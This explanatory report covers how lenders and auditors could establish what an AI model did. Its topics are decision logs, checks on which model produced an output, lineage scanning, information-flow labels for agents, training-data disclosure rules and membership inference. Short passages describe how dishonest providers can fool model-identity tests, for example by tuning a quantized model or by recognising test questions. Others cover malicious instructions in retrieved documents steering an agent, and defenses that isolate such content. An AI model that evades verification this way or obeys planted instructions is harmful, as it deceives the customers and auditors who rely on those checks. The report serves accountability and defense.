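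Technical standards should eventually fill in the details. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes two that were under way in June 2026. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. It covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international work and is meant to give companies that follow it a presumption of compliance with the Act. It was still at the enquiry stage, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the duties begin.

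### Full logs and data protection

A log complete enough to reconstruct a loan decision may hold a second copy of the applicant's income, debts, address and credit report, which the lender's staff could misuse or a thief could steal. Fuller records also create legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros points out that if Copilot's records list every file the assistant consulted, the other side in a lawsuit could demand all those files.

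Ojewale and colleagues advise logging as little personal content as possible and preferring metadata to raw text. Their library can store a hash of each request and response instead of the text. If the applicant kept a copy of what she submitted, she could prove that it matches the log. But an auditor with only the hash can't read the application or rerun the model on it, so the log is much less useful for reconstructing the decision.

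Hashing also does not keep a value secret if there are few possibilities, as Beshane notes. An income in whole euros has perhaps 200,000 likely values, and a computer can hash all of them in about a second and find the one that matches.

A better compromise is to encrypt the full content, store it separately and put only its hash in the chain. In the Agent Flight Recorder, each entry has its own key, so the lender can let an auditor read three entries out of a thousand. To erase someone's data, the lender destroys the key and leaves the chain intact. But the software derives each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, so an applicant's data can still be recovered until the batch key is deleted too. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether this kind of erasure satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, how long the lender keeps the data and whether the remaining metadata can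 identify the person. Erasing the data also means that nobody can reconstruct the decision.

### Present in the input, or part of the reason?

Suppose the lender's log is intact, complete and accurate. It shows that the model received the application, a credit report, the lending policy and a note saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model then recommended a refusal. The log can't show whether the note changed the recommendation or whether the model would have refused anyone with the applicant's debts, because the entries would be the same in both cases.

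Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that audit trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". Bindschaedler and colleagues write that when a malicious instruction in a retrieved document has led an agent to do harm, investigators must trace which content "influenced" each action, and this requires recording the sources with each event. This record narrows the search to the documents that the model had. It can also rule out a document, since a note that never reached the model can't have influenced that recommendation, but this inference requires a complete log, which Copilot's users lacked. If the note is in the log, the auditor still has to remove it and run the model again to find out whether it mattered.

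## Can anyone prove which model produced an output?

Suppose the lender's log lists "loan-model-3.2" as the model that refused the applicant. The lender's software wrote that name, and a hash chain can't show that the name is correct. A lender that rents its model from an AI provider may know only which name it requested. DeepSeek (2026) announced that requests for its retired model deepseek-v4-flash would temporarily go to the newer V4.1-Flash. A customer whose software kept requesting the old name could have logged that name both before and after the switch, even though a different model produced the later outputs.

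DeepSeek announced this change, but some sellers appear to substitute models secretly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers that offer well-known models without disclosing where the answers come from. They tested 24 services from three resellers with questions designed to tell models apart. Eleven failed the identity check, and three more gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 84% of the time through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

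Earlier audits also don't apply to a model that has been secretly swapped in, because they cover only the model the auditor tested. Zhang and colleagues found 187 academic papers that had used such resellers, and any safety results in those papers may describe a different model from the one they name.

### Testing the answers from outside

The easiest check requires only black-box access to the service and a trusted source of answers from the advertised model. The tester sends the same prompts to both and calculates whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, in which the tester takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model.

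An honest provider can fail a test like this. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists several legitimate reasons why answers differ, including temperature, repetition penalties and default system instructions. These tend to shift all the answers slightly, whereas a provider that secretly sends a few requests to a cheaper model produces a few answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give. The paper's method, which searches for those unlikely answers, detected low rates of substitution with few queries while limiting the rate of false alarms.

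A dishonest provider can also pass these tests. One simple test measures the average probability that the advertised model assigns to the answers. Karvonen and colleagues ran a model with 4-bit quantization, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory and computation, and adjusted the temperature until this average matched the original model's. The test then did little better than chance at telling the two apart. A provider that recognises test questions could also use the advertised model only for those. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of evasion, among other attacks, on existing tests in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

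Even a reliable test would show only how the service behaved during the test, not which model refused the applicant last month.

### Why the same model can give different results

Someone can check a past output by rerunning the named model on the recorded input. But the same model can give different answers to the same input, even at temperature zero. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 such runs of one large model produced 80 different outputs.

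The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of the additions still affects the result.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a graphics processor (GPU) gets the same result every time it multiplies the same two large tables of numbers. The order in which it adds numbers usually changes because servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The lab calls this the main reason that results vary (quoted in Willison, 2025). The type and number of GPUs also matter, according to *Understanding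 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

Most of these differences are too small to change a word. But when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the text. In a borderline case, a loan recommendation could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server.

Engineers can fix the order of the additions, and the overhead of doing so has been falling. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts it at about 61.5% for an early version and about 34% for a later one. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that must be repeatable can cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, while *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead in its own system.

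The fix is also incomplete. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of two common serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, while varying the batches, the way the software split the prompt, and its reuse of earlier computation. Three of four configurations gave exactly the same numbers every time with Llama 3.1 8B, but none did with Gemma 3 4B. The researchers' own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it is slower than the two programs' normal modes.

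### Rechecking a sample of outputs

If exact repetition isn't available, the checker needs a tolerance. The main method in *DiFR* works as follows:

1. The provider keeps the prompt, the output and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.
2. The checker runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and output, and works out which token it would have chosen at each position with the same seed.
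3. Where the tokens differ, the checker records how strongly the trusted copy preferred its own choice.
4. The checker averages these scores and flags the output if the average is higher than honest runs on various GPUs and setups normally produce.

More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. With 300 tokens of output, the method distinguished a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly. Detection was harder when only the model's temporary memory was stored less precisely, and usually required 1,000–5,000 tokens. A one-word recommendation would provide too little evidence, but a long chain of thought might provide enough. The method adds almost no work for the provider, and the checker can process a finished text three to five times as fast as a model typically writes one.

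The tolerance also depends on what the checker accepts as the same model. For one model, an honest run with different software deviated about as much as a run with the less precise memory. Karvonen and colleagues left that software out of their main honest group. Including it might have made the tolerance too wide to detect the memory change, but leaving it out means an honest provider using that software could fail the check.

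The recheck requires the model's weights, the full prompt and the seed. An applicant has none of these for a lender's private model, so she would have to rely on a regulator or an independent auditor. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for investigating accidents caused by AI agents, limits exact replay to fixed software and weights, with requests run one at a time. For models on someone else's servers, it offers only statistical evidence from repeated runs.

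The checker doesn't need to recompute everything. Suppose a provider sends 10% of requests to another model and a recheck always detects it. One randomly chosen recheck has a 90% chance of missing the substitution, and 29 have a chance of 0.9²⁹, or about 5%, of all missing it. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about 95%. In general, if a share p of requests goes to another model, k rechecks find at least one with probability:

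1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the provider sends only 1% of requests to a different model, the checker needs 299 rechecks for the same 95% chance of catching at least one. If it sends 10% but each recheck detects only half of the substitutions, 29 rechecks have about a 77% chance of catching one. The provider must also hand over the outputs before it learns which requests will be rechecked.

Even if all 29 outputs pass, another model could have produced the applicant's refusal. Someone has to recheck her case to find out.

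### Hardware attestation

Attestation relies on a processor that can run software in a protected area, closed even to the owner of the machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for public funding decisions that a lender could adapt:

1. The organisation publishes the hashes of the approved model, software, instructions and assessment criteria.
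2. At startup, the processor computes the hashes of what it has actually loaded and signs them with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
3. An independent party compares the signed hashes with the published ones. The signed statement includes a one-time number, so nobody can reuse an old one.

This establishes what the machine loaded, but linking a particular refusal to the model requires a separate signed statement. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the protected software signs a statement that links the model, the input and the system instructions to the output. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the software stops if the model's hash differs from that of the audited model, and each answer comes with a signed link to the audit result. The applicant could then confirm that her refusal came from the audited model.

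She would still have to trust the manufacturer. Someone would also have to inspect the approved software, because a hash identifies a program without showing what it does. Researchers have found weaknesses in this kind of hardware, so a valid signature is not absolute proof.

Attestation is now fast enough to use for every decision. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) found that Nvidia's H100 GPUs processed 4–8% less text in protected mode. For the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of about 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and tested only speed, not whether the protection holds. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU, mostly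 because it ran on conventional processors.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that conceals the weights but prevents the provider from switching to different weights later. With each output, the provider supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that output from that input. The customer can verify the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a hardware manufacturer.

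However, the proof doesn't show that the committed weights are the advertised model. According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), the verifier accepts if any weights matching the commitment produce the output. An auditor would therefore have to examine the model and confirm that the public commitment matches it.

Creating the proof is the slow part. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the existing system zkLLM on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and found that it took 388 seconds to create a proof and 2.4 seconds to verify it. The paper's own method takes milliseconds for both but rests on weaker assumptions. *NanoZK* (2026) is meant for uses where a proof can take minutes, such as regulatory attestation and sampled audits. A proof for a loan refusal could usually take that long, since American lenders have 30 days to notify the applicant.

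Many of these systems prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while the real model uses rounded decimals. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the two can give different results, in which case even an honest provider can't produce a proof for the output it sent. Song's system instead checks random samples of the real computation and allows for rounding. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, creating a proof took 450 seconds on a GPU. An ordinary processor can verify a proof of that size in about 10 milliseconds.

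The sampling weakens the guarantee considerably. With the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, in every response and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song has also not yet proved that the version that was timed keeps the private information hidden.

### Proving where an explanation came from

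The same technique can cover explanations. A lender could refuse the applicant with one model and compute her explanation from another that looks fairer. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to prevent this for LIME explanations. The lender commits in advance to its model and to LIME's settings. It then gives each applicant the prediction, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model. The lender and the applicant each supply a random number used to generate LIME's altered copies of the input, so the lender can't keep redrawing them until it likes the result.

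Creating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, and verifying one took 0.12 seconds. The neural networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 units, and the other models combined five or six decision trees. Many credit models are larger than these, but far smaller than a language model.

Something similar might have helped CK. D&B could have proved that its secret formula, applied to her data, gave a particular score, without disclosing the formula or other customers' records. The phone operator would still have had to show that it had acted on that score.

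This kind of proof rules out a fabricated explanation, but the lender can still commit to the LIME settings that produce the explanation it prefers, unless a regulator has fixed those settings.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the proof would be just as valid for a model trained to give innocent-looking explanations of biased predictions. It would also be valid if the lender had entered the wrong debt figure, because the proof shows only what the model computed from the data it received.

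## What does scanning for data flows show?

If the applicant's debt figure was wrong, someone has to find out where it came from and which other systems now hold it. In a large company, no single person knows all the routes that data can take. *Data-flow scanning* uses software to search for these routes and join them into a *lineage graph*. Each point in the graph is something that holds or uses data, such as a form, a table or a model. A link between two points, called an edge, represents data moving from one to the other. The strength of the evidence for an edge depends on how the scanner found it.

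### Building the graph

Meta (2025) describes in detail how it traces the religion that people enter in Facebook Dating. It is not allowed to use this information to personalise its other products, so it needs to know where the information goes. Before tracing anything, Meta had to list its data stores and programs, record their structure and label each field by its content. This took several years because it had millions of them.

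Software can do some of the labelling, but it makes many mistakes. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (Telkamp and Hulsebos, 2025) tested detectors on 2,061 table columns. Google's commercial tool found 63% of the sensitive columns, and only 53% of the columns it flagged were sensitive. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool, did about the same. A language model that could see the rest of the table found 94%, and 73% of its flags were correct.

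Results also vary by type of data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports tests of four detectors on old business documents. Presidio caught 97% of the documents that contained an American Social Security number, but Microsoft's Azure service caught only 70%. The researchers had recorded eleven types of sensitive data, seven of which none of the tools could detect. If a scanner doesn't recognise that a column contains postcodes, it won't trace that column as postcode data.

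One way scanners find edges is by reading a program's code without running it, which shows where data *could* flow. Meta warns that this produces false alarms when the program never executes that code. It also misses many flows. The nearest available measurement concerns security flaws, which scanners also find by following data through a program. *PyFlow* (Yao, Gu and Yan, 2026) tested scanners on 108 known flaws in 62 Python projects. The best existing scanner found 40.7% of them, Bearer, which also looks for personal data, found 35.2%, and the paper's own tool found 48.1%. Python is hard to analyse because a program often determines which function to call only while it is running. The rates for personal data could be better or worse.

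Scanners also read database queries. *LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) draws an edge between two columns if a change in the first could change the second. It separates columns that supply values from columns a query only refers to. Suppose a query copies the income and debts of everyone who lives in certain postcodes. The result contains no postcodes, but the postcodes determined whose records are in it. In the paper's example, an older tool left out real columns and added ones that don't exist, while the language model GPT-4o found the columns that supplied values but missed some that the query only referred to. Meta applies this kind of analysis to logs of queries its systems have run, so the resulting edges are evidence of what happened.

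Meta's Privacy Probes observe programs at run time. For a sample of requests, they compare the values that arrive with the values the program stores or sends on. If "Buddhist" arrives and "Buddhist" appears inside a longer record, the probe reports a flow with high confidence. If a list of two religions arrives and the program stores only the number 2, the values don't match, so the probe gives the pair low confidence and leaves it to human reviewers.

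Other edges come from written settings. Meta reads the configuration of each training job, which names the dataset and the features that a model will use. Snowflake's *Data lineage for Cortex Agents* (2026) describes a similar function for AI agents, which shows the data an agent "can reach" through the tools in its specification, whether or not the agent has ever opened it.

| How the scanner found the edge | What the edge means | How it can mislead |
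|---|---|---|
| Reading program code | Data could flow | The program may never run that code |
| Reading logs of past queries | A query did use these columns | The scanner may misread the query |
| Comparing values at run time | Data did flow in a sampled request | Short, common values can match by chance |
| Reading a configuration | Someone declared that data would flow | The system may use less than this, or more |

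### The postcode's path

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the lender's model uses postcodes. The scan finds three edges:

1. From the application form to a table of applications. A run-time probe saw the same postcode in both.
2. From that table to the feature store, a database that supplies prepared inputs to models. A logged query copied the postcode column.
3. From the feature store to loan-model-3.2. The training configuration lists the postcode as an input.

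The regulator now knows that the path exists and which version of the model it feeds. If the lender had denied using location data, the path would be strong evidence against that denial. For the debt figure, someone could also follow the graph forward from the credit bureau's file to find every other system that received the record of the repaid loan and needs to correct it.

But the graph doesn't show whether the model gave the postcode any weight, so finding out whether the postcode changed this refusal requires a rerun test. The graph also describes columns rather than individual applicants, so it would look the same if this applicant had left the postcode blank.

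Removing the path wouldn't guarantee that the model ignores location, either. Suppose the lender stops copying postcodes into the feature store, but the model still receives the name of the branch where each person applied. Most people choose a branch near home. No program calculated the branch from the postcode, so the data-flow map has no edge between them. An auditor could discover the relationship by testing how well the model's remaining inputs predict people's postcodes, which requires the data itself, not only a map of it.

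### When the scan finds no path

An auditor can check a path that the scanner has found by opening the query or reading the configuration. When the scanner finds nothing, the auditor has nothing to open, and there are many ways to miss a real path:

- The scan may not cover the system. Snowflake began recording agents' data sources in September 2026, and an agent stays out of the graph until someone commits a new version of it.
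- An outside supplier may have used the data. If the credit bureau uses postcodes to calculate a score, the lender's scan begins with the finished score.
- Someone may have copied a file. An analyst can download a table, edit it in a spreadsheet and upload it under another name.
- The data may have changed form. If the lender replaces each postcode with the default rate in that area, a probe that looks for matching values won't find the postcode.
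- The scan may not have finished. The tool by Yao and colleagues ran out of time on 45 of 206 program versions, and the researchers counted each of these as finding nothing.

A scan that finds no path may be only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose the postcode reaches the model in 50 of 100 cases, and a scanner finds 40% of real paths and never reports a false one. It finds 20 paths and reports nothing in the other 80 cases, 30 of which have a real path. After a scan that finds nothing, the auditor's estimate of the chance that the model receives the postcode should therefore fall only from 50% to 37.5%. With a scanner that finds 95% of paths, it would fall to about 5%. Long paths are harder to find in full. If a scanner has a 90% chance of finding each of three edges, independently of the others, it finds the whole path only 73% of the time.

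No one appears to have independently measured how many flows a complete lineage scanner finds in a working company. The only tests are of components, like those above. *Lineage Quality Measurement* (2024), by Kim, Lambert and Logozzo, three Meta employees, acknowledges that every approach can miss flows and report false ones, and proposes a common framework for measuring these errors. A lender that offers a clean scan as evidence should at least list the systems the scan covered. It could also plant some known flows and report how many the scanner found.

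### Provenance records from suppliers

A lender can't scan a credit bureau's systems, but the bureau could send a description with its data. W3C's *PROV-DM* has for years provided a general format for such records, covering the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data. The Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, has since written provenance standards for companies, with eight core areas of metadata (data that describes other data), as Bobbit explains in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*.

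In March 2025, the standards organisation OASIS (2025) announced a committee to develop these into formal technical standards, with support from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and others. OASIS's *Call for Participation* gives the aim as consistent tags for databases, tables and single columns. The committee finished a draft on 7 May 2026, with public comments due by 12 June (OASIS, *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026). The draft is meant to let software check the origin, quality and intended use of data automatically.

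With such a standard, the bureau could declare, in a form the lender's scanner can read, that it used postcodes to calculate its score. The scanner could then add the missing edge, but only as a declared one. If the bureau leaves postcodes out of its description, the standard doesn't correct the omission.

### Labels that travel with the data

A lineage graph works best for routes that data takes repeatedly. An agent built on a language model may take a different route for each application, such as requesting a payslip for one and searching old emails for the next. *Information-flow labels* track data while the agent works. Software gives every item a label, such as its source or the people who may read it, and gives every result the combined labels of whatever went into it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which A,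 B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may then read a text that draws on both.

In an ordinary program, the software can identify which values a calculation uses, so a sum of salary and bonus gets only the labels of those two values. But a language model processes all the text in its context, and any part of that text could affect any word it writes. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes tracking labels through this process as an open challenge.

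Searching the output for copied text misses some data flows. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes explicit propagation, in which fragments of a source reappear in the output, from implicit propagation, in which the source affects what the agent decides without appearing. If the branch manager's note leads the loan model to recommend a refusal, the recommendation may contain none of the note's words. The safe rule is therefore to give everything the model writes the labels of everything in its context.

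This rule captures every influence from the context, but an auditor learns very little from it. Every recommendation gets the labels of the application, the credit report, the lending policy and the note, whether or not they affected it. The agent then reads its own earlier output, which adds more labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this a "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up labelled "everything".

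Labels tell an auditor more if the system keeps some material away from the model. Costa and colleagues built an agent system called FIDES that does this:

1. A tool returns an item, such as the branch manager's note, whose label is more restrictive than that of the current context.
2. FIDES stores the note and shows the model only a name for it. The model can have another tool file or forward the note without reading it.
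3. If the model needs a fact from the note, a second model reads it and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The second model can't use any tools.

If the loan model recommends a refusal without receiving the note or any answer drawn from it, the recommendation doesn't get the note's label. The missing label is good evidence that the model didn't use the note, much better than a missing path in a scan, because the system controls what enters the context. However, the guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove covers only direct flows of data, so a note could still have an indirect effect by changing which steps the agent takes. Keeping material apart also reduced performance by 6.3% on a standard set of agent tasks.

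Costa and colleagues also mention a method that identifies which messages influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone. The new answer needs fewer labels because the model had less text in its context.

Labels can also help trace copied files. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a system that labels the files an agent's commands create or change, and keeps those labels after the session ends. The system can therefore trace a copy of a postcode table that the agent makes, but not one that an analyst makes outside the system.

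### What Data Journeys promises

In April 2025, the American company Relyance AI launched Data Journeys, a product that traces data from source code to AI models. In its launch statement, Relyance AI (2025) promised "complete" visibility, the "why" behind the use of data, and "visual proof of data handling". Its chief executive, Abhi Sharma, told VentureBeat that the product gives companies a "mathematical proof point" that they are using data appropriately.

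The product starts by analysing source code. Shakhbulatov (2025) writes in *Real-time data flow tracking* that the company's software also uses live connections, links to outside services, and records of what goes into and out of AI models. Combining these sources makes sense because they miss different things.

In Sharma's most convincing example, an engineer at a retailer that was changing its payment processor accidentally wrote code that stored credit card details in plain text under the wrong column name. Data Journeys caught the mistake when the engineer submitted the code. Code scanning is well suited to such mistakes because a warning that data could flow somewhere is most useful before any data has moved.

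Sharma also said that customers save 70–80% of the time they spend on compliance documents and evidence, and can answer questions about their data in minutes instead of hours. These are the vendor's own figures, and they measure speed, not accuracy. Neither the launch statement nor VentureBeat's report gives an error rate.

A program can prove mathematically that a lineage graph contains no path from the postcode to the loan model. This proves that the lender keeps the postcode out of the model only if the graph includes every flow of data in the company and its suppliers, which a scanner can't establish. Whether the lender is using the data appropriately also depends on facts outside the graph, such as what the applicant consented to.

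The promise to reveal the "why" is ambiguous. Source code may show why the lender collects postcodes, for example to verify addresses, but the publicity also talks about explaining models' decisions. SiliconANGLE's *Relyance AI’s new data tracking tool paves the way for greater AI* (2025) reported that the product would let models show why they reached a conclusion, including in loan approvals. Relyance AI itself warned that companies without this kind of context are "blind" to why an AI denied a mortgage loan.

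Sharma makes a fair point that a model's mistakes often come from what happened to the data before the model ran. In the case of the applicant's repaid loan, the graph could lead an investigator to the bureau's outdated file. But if all her data were correct and the model rejected her application because of how it weighs debt against income, the graph would be the same as for someone who got the loan.

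## Can anyone establish what data a model was trained on?

Models also take in data during training, before anyone uses them. Suppose the loan applicant once described her debts on a public web forum, and the lender uses a language model from an outside provider. She wants to know whether the provider trained the model on her post. A lineage graph of the lender's systems can't show this, because the training happened elsewhere. She can look for records of the training data or test the model for traces of the post.

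### Licences and dataset descriptions

Developers often train models on datasets that other people compiled, and rely on the compilers' descriptions. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the sources and licences of 1,858 datasets that developers use to fine-tune language models (train them further for particular kinds of task). It found that on popular sites hosting such datasets, more than 70% of licences were missing and error rates exceeded 50%. Even a correct licence shows only the terms on which the compiler released the dataset, not whether the people whose posts are in it consented.

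Models often come with no description either. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, the usual summary of what a model is and how its developer made it.

### What the EU and California require

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for:

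- the amount of text, images, audio and video, each within one of three very broad ranges;
- the name of every large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type;
- the internet domains that supplied the most scraped content (the top 10%, or fewer for small companies);
- whether the provider used licensed data, data from its own users, or text and images generated by other AI models.

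The applicant could learn from the list of domains that the provider had scraped her forum, if the forum is large enough to be listed. She couldn't learn whether it had scraped her post, because the template doesn't require providers to list individual pages or works. The Commission recommends that providers answer questions about domains missing from the list, but this is voluntary. The Commission's AI Office can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to meet the mandatory requirements, but the office doesn't check whether a provider used a specific work.

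Providers have disclosed less than the template asks for. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one dataset, Common Crawl, which is a public archive of web pages released in dated versions, but doesn't specify the version. The template asks for domain names, but OpenAI lists kinds of site instead, including "community and general-interest sites", which might cover the applicant's forum. When asked whether it has licensing agreements with rightsholders, OpenAI added its own box marked "Other" and ticked that instead of "yes" or "no".

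In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawls. It assessed 39 summaries, whereas Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five in January, none of them from the six prominent providers they checked first. The average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. These grades come from reading the summaries, so they measure how fully and clearly a provider answered, and a complete but false summary could get an A. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

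California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems released since 2022. It requires developers to publish twelve items (*Civil Code section 3111*), including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer first used them. But according to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), developers need only give a "high-level summary", which the law doesn't define, and there is no compliance mechanism. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), OpenAI disclosed only, on copyright, that its datasets include "data that may be protected by copyright" and data in the public domain. Almost any large collection of web pages contains both kinds of data.

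Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging California's law. A court refused to suspend the law in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)), and the case was before an appeals court in July (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). Neither this law nor the EU's summary requirement would apply to a conventional scoring model that a lender trained on its own loan records.

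The records are much more useful when a developer publishes the training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues needed documents that OLMo 2 had never trained on. They searched 8.3 tebibytes of its training data for passages of at least 40 words shared with their candidate documents, and had to discard 156 candidates they had expected to be new. The applicant could search a dataset like this for her post, but she would still have to trust the institute's claim that it had trained the model on that dataset and nothing else.

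### Membership inference

Without the dataset, she has to test the model. *Membership inference* means deciding from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training data. Training a language model on a text raises the probability it assigns to that text. The simplest test therefore counts the post as training data if the model assigns it a probability above a threshold.

A model can assign high probability to text it was not trained on. A post full of stock phrases can get a higher probability than an unusual post that was in the training data. A better test compares the probability the model assigns to a post with the probability assigned by a reference model that was not trained on it, since both models will assign high probability to stock phrases.

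A test used to support an accusation must rarely flag items that weren't in the training data, and a good average score doesn't guarantee that. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should report how many training items a test catches while wrongly flagging only a very small share of other items, such as one in a thousand. Most earlier tests did poorly by that standard.

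Membership tests have often given weak results on large language models, and some of the better results were misleading. Researchers commonly compared documents from before a model's training cutoff with documents from after it. The later documents mention later events, so a program can separate the two groups without using the model. Das and colleagues did this on several published benchmarks and beat the best reported membership tests.

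Banaei and colleagues removed such differences with a controlled experiment:

1. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and how predictable the model found them.
2. For each pair, a coin flip decided which document to insert into the training data and which to hold out.
3. They repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, with the chosen documents replacing other text.
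4. They compared the result with the institute's own model, which had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the replaced text.

Across the 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents in which one document was inserted once, training raised the probability of each token by about 2.2% on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. Training therefore has a measurable effect, but it is small compared with the variation between documents. Tests without a reference model did barely better than guessing. When the institute's model was the reference and the threshold wrongly flagged 1% of the held-out documents, the main test detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones.

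Suppose someone tests 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data. The test correctly flags about eight of the 200 and wrongly flags about 998 others, so more than 99% of the documents it flags were not in the training data.

Repetition makes documents much easier to identify. The test caught 41% of research papers inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though each figure rests on only about 100 pairs. Documents inserted early in the stage are harder to identify because later training overwrote their effect, leaving at most 21% of its peak by the end. Short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were easier to identify than research papers, and the test caught 52% of them when each kind of document had a separate threshold. However, testing a post requires a near-identical model that never trained on it, which the applicant has no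 way to get.

Testing a whole collection is far easier, because small effects add up. Thirteen matched pairs were enough to detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test needed 87 pairs when it used a weaker reference, the published version of the model from before the training stage. A newspaper with thousands of articles therefore has a much better chance of detecting training on its work than a person with one post, if it also has comparable articles that the developer certainly did not use.

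### Finding a fair comparison

That condition is hard to meet outside an experiment. The false-positive rate is the chance that the test would point to the post when the provider had never used it. To measure it directly, someone would have to train the model many times without the post and count how often the test still pointed to it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is impossible for commercial models, because their training data and methods are secret and training them is very expensive. The usual substitutes for direct measurement all have faults.

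Articles published after the cutoff date differ in subject and style from earlier ones. Articles from just before and just after it are more alike, but the provider may have scraped the site a year earlier or kept adding data after the official cutoff. Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts has a subtler problem, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and Leo Osborne had been equally likely. A model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles that were written because the books were published.

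*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often flagged items that only resembled a training item, and described a hypothetical defendant using this to discredit an auditor in court. In the OLMo experiment, research papers that the model never trained on also became about 4.3% more probable per token, because it had trained on other papers. Training on a particular paper added only about 2.3% more. An accuser who compared the two models without matched papers would mostly have measured the effect of training on similar documents.

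### A test with a known error rate

The coin flip made the OLMo experiment fair, and a website owner can build the same kind of randomness into a page before publishing it:

1. Generate 1,000 random strings of letters and digits.
2. Choose one at random and publish only that one, for example hidden in the page's code where readers won't see it.
3. When a new model comes out, measure how probable it finds each of the 1,000 strings, and rank them.

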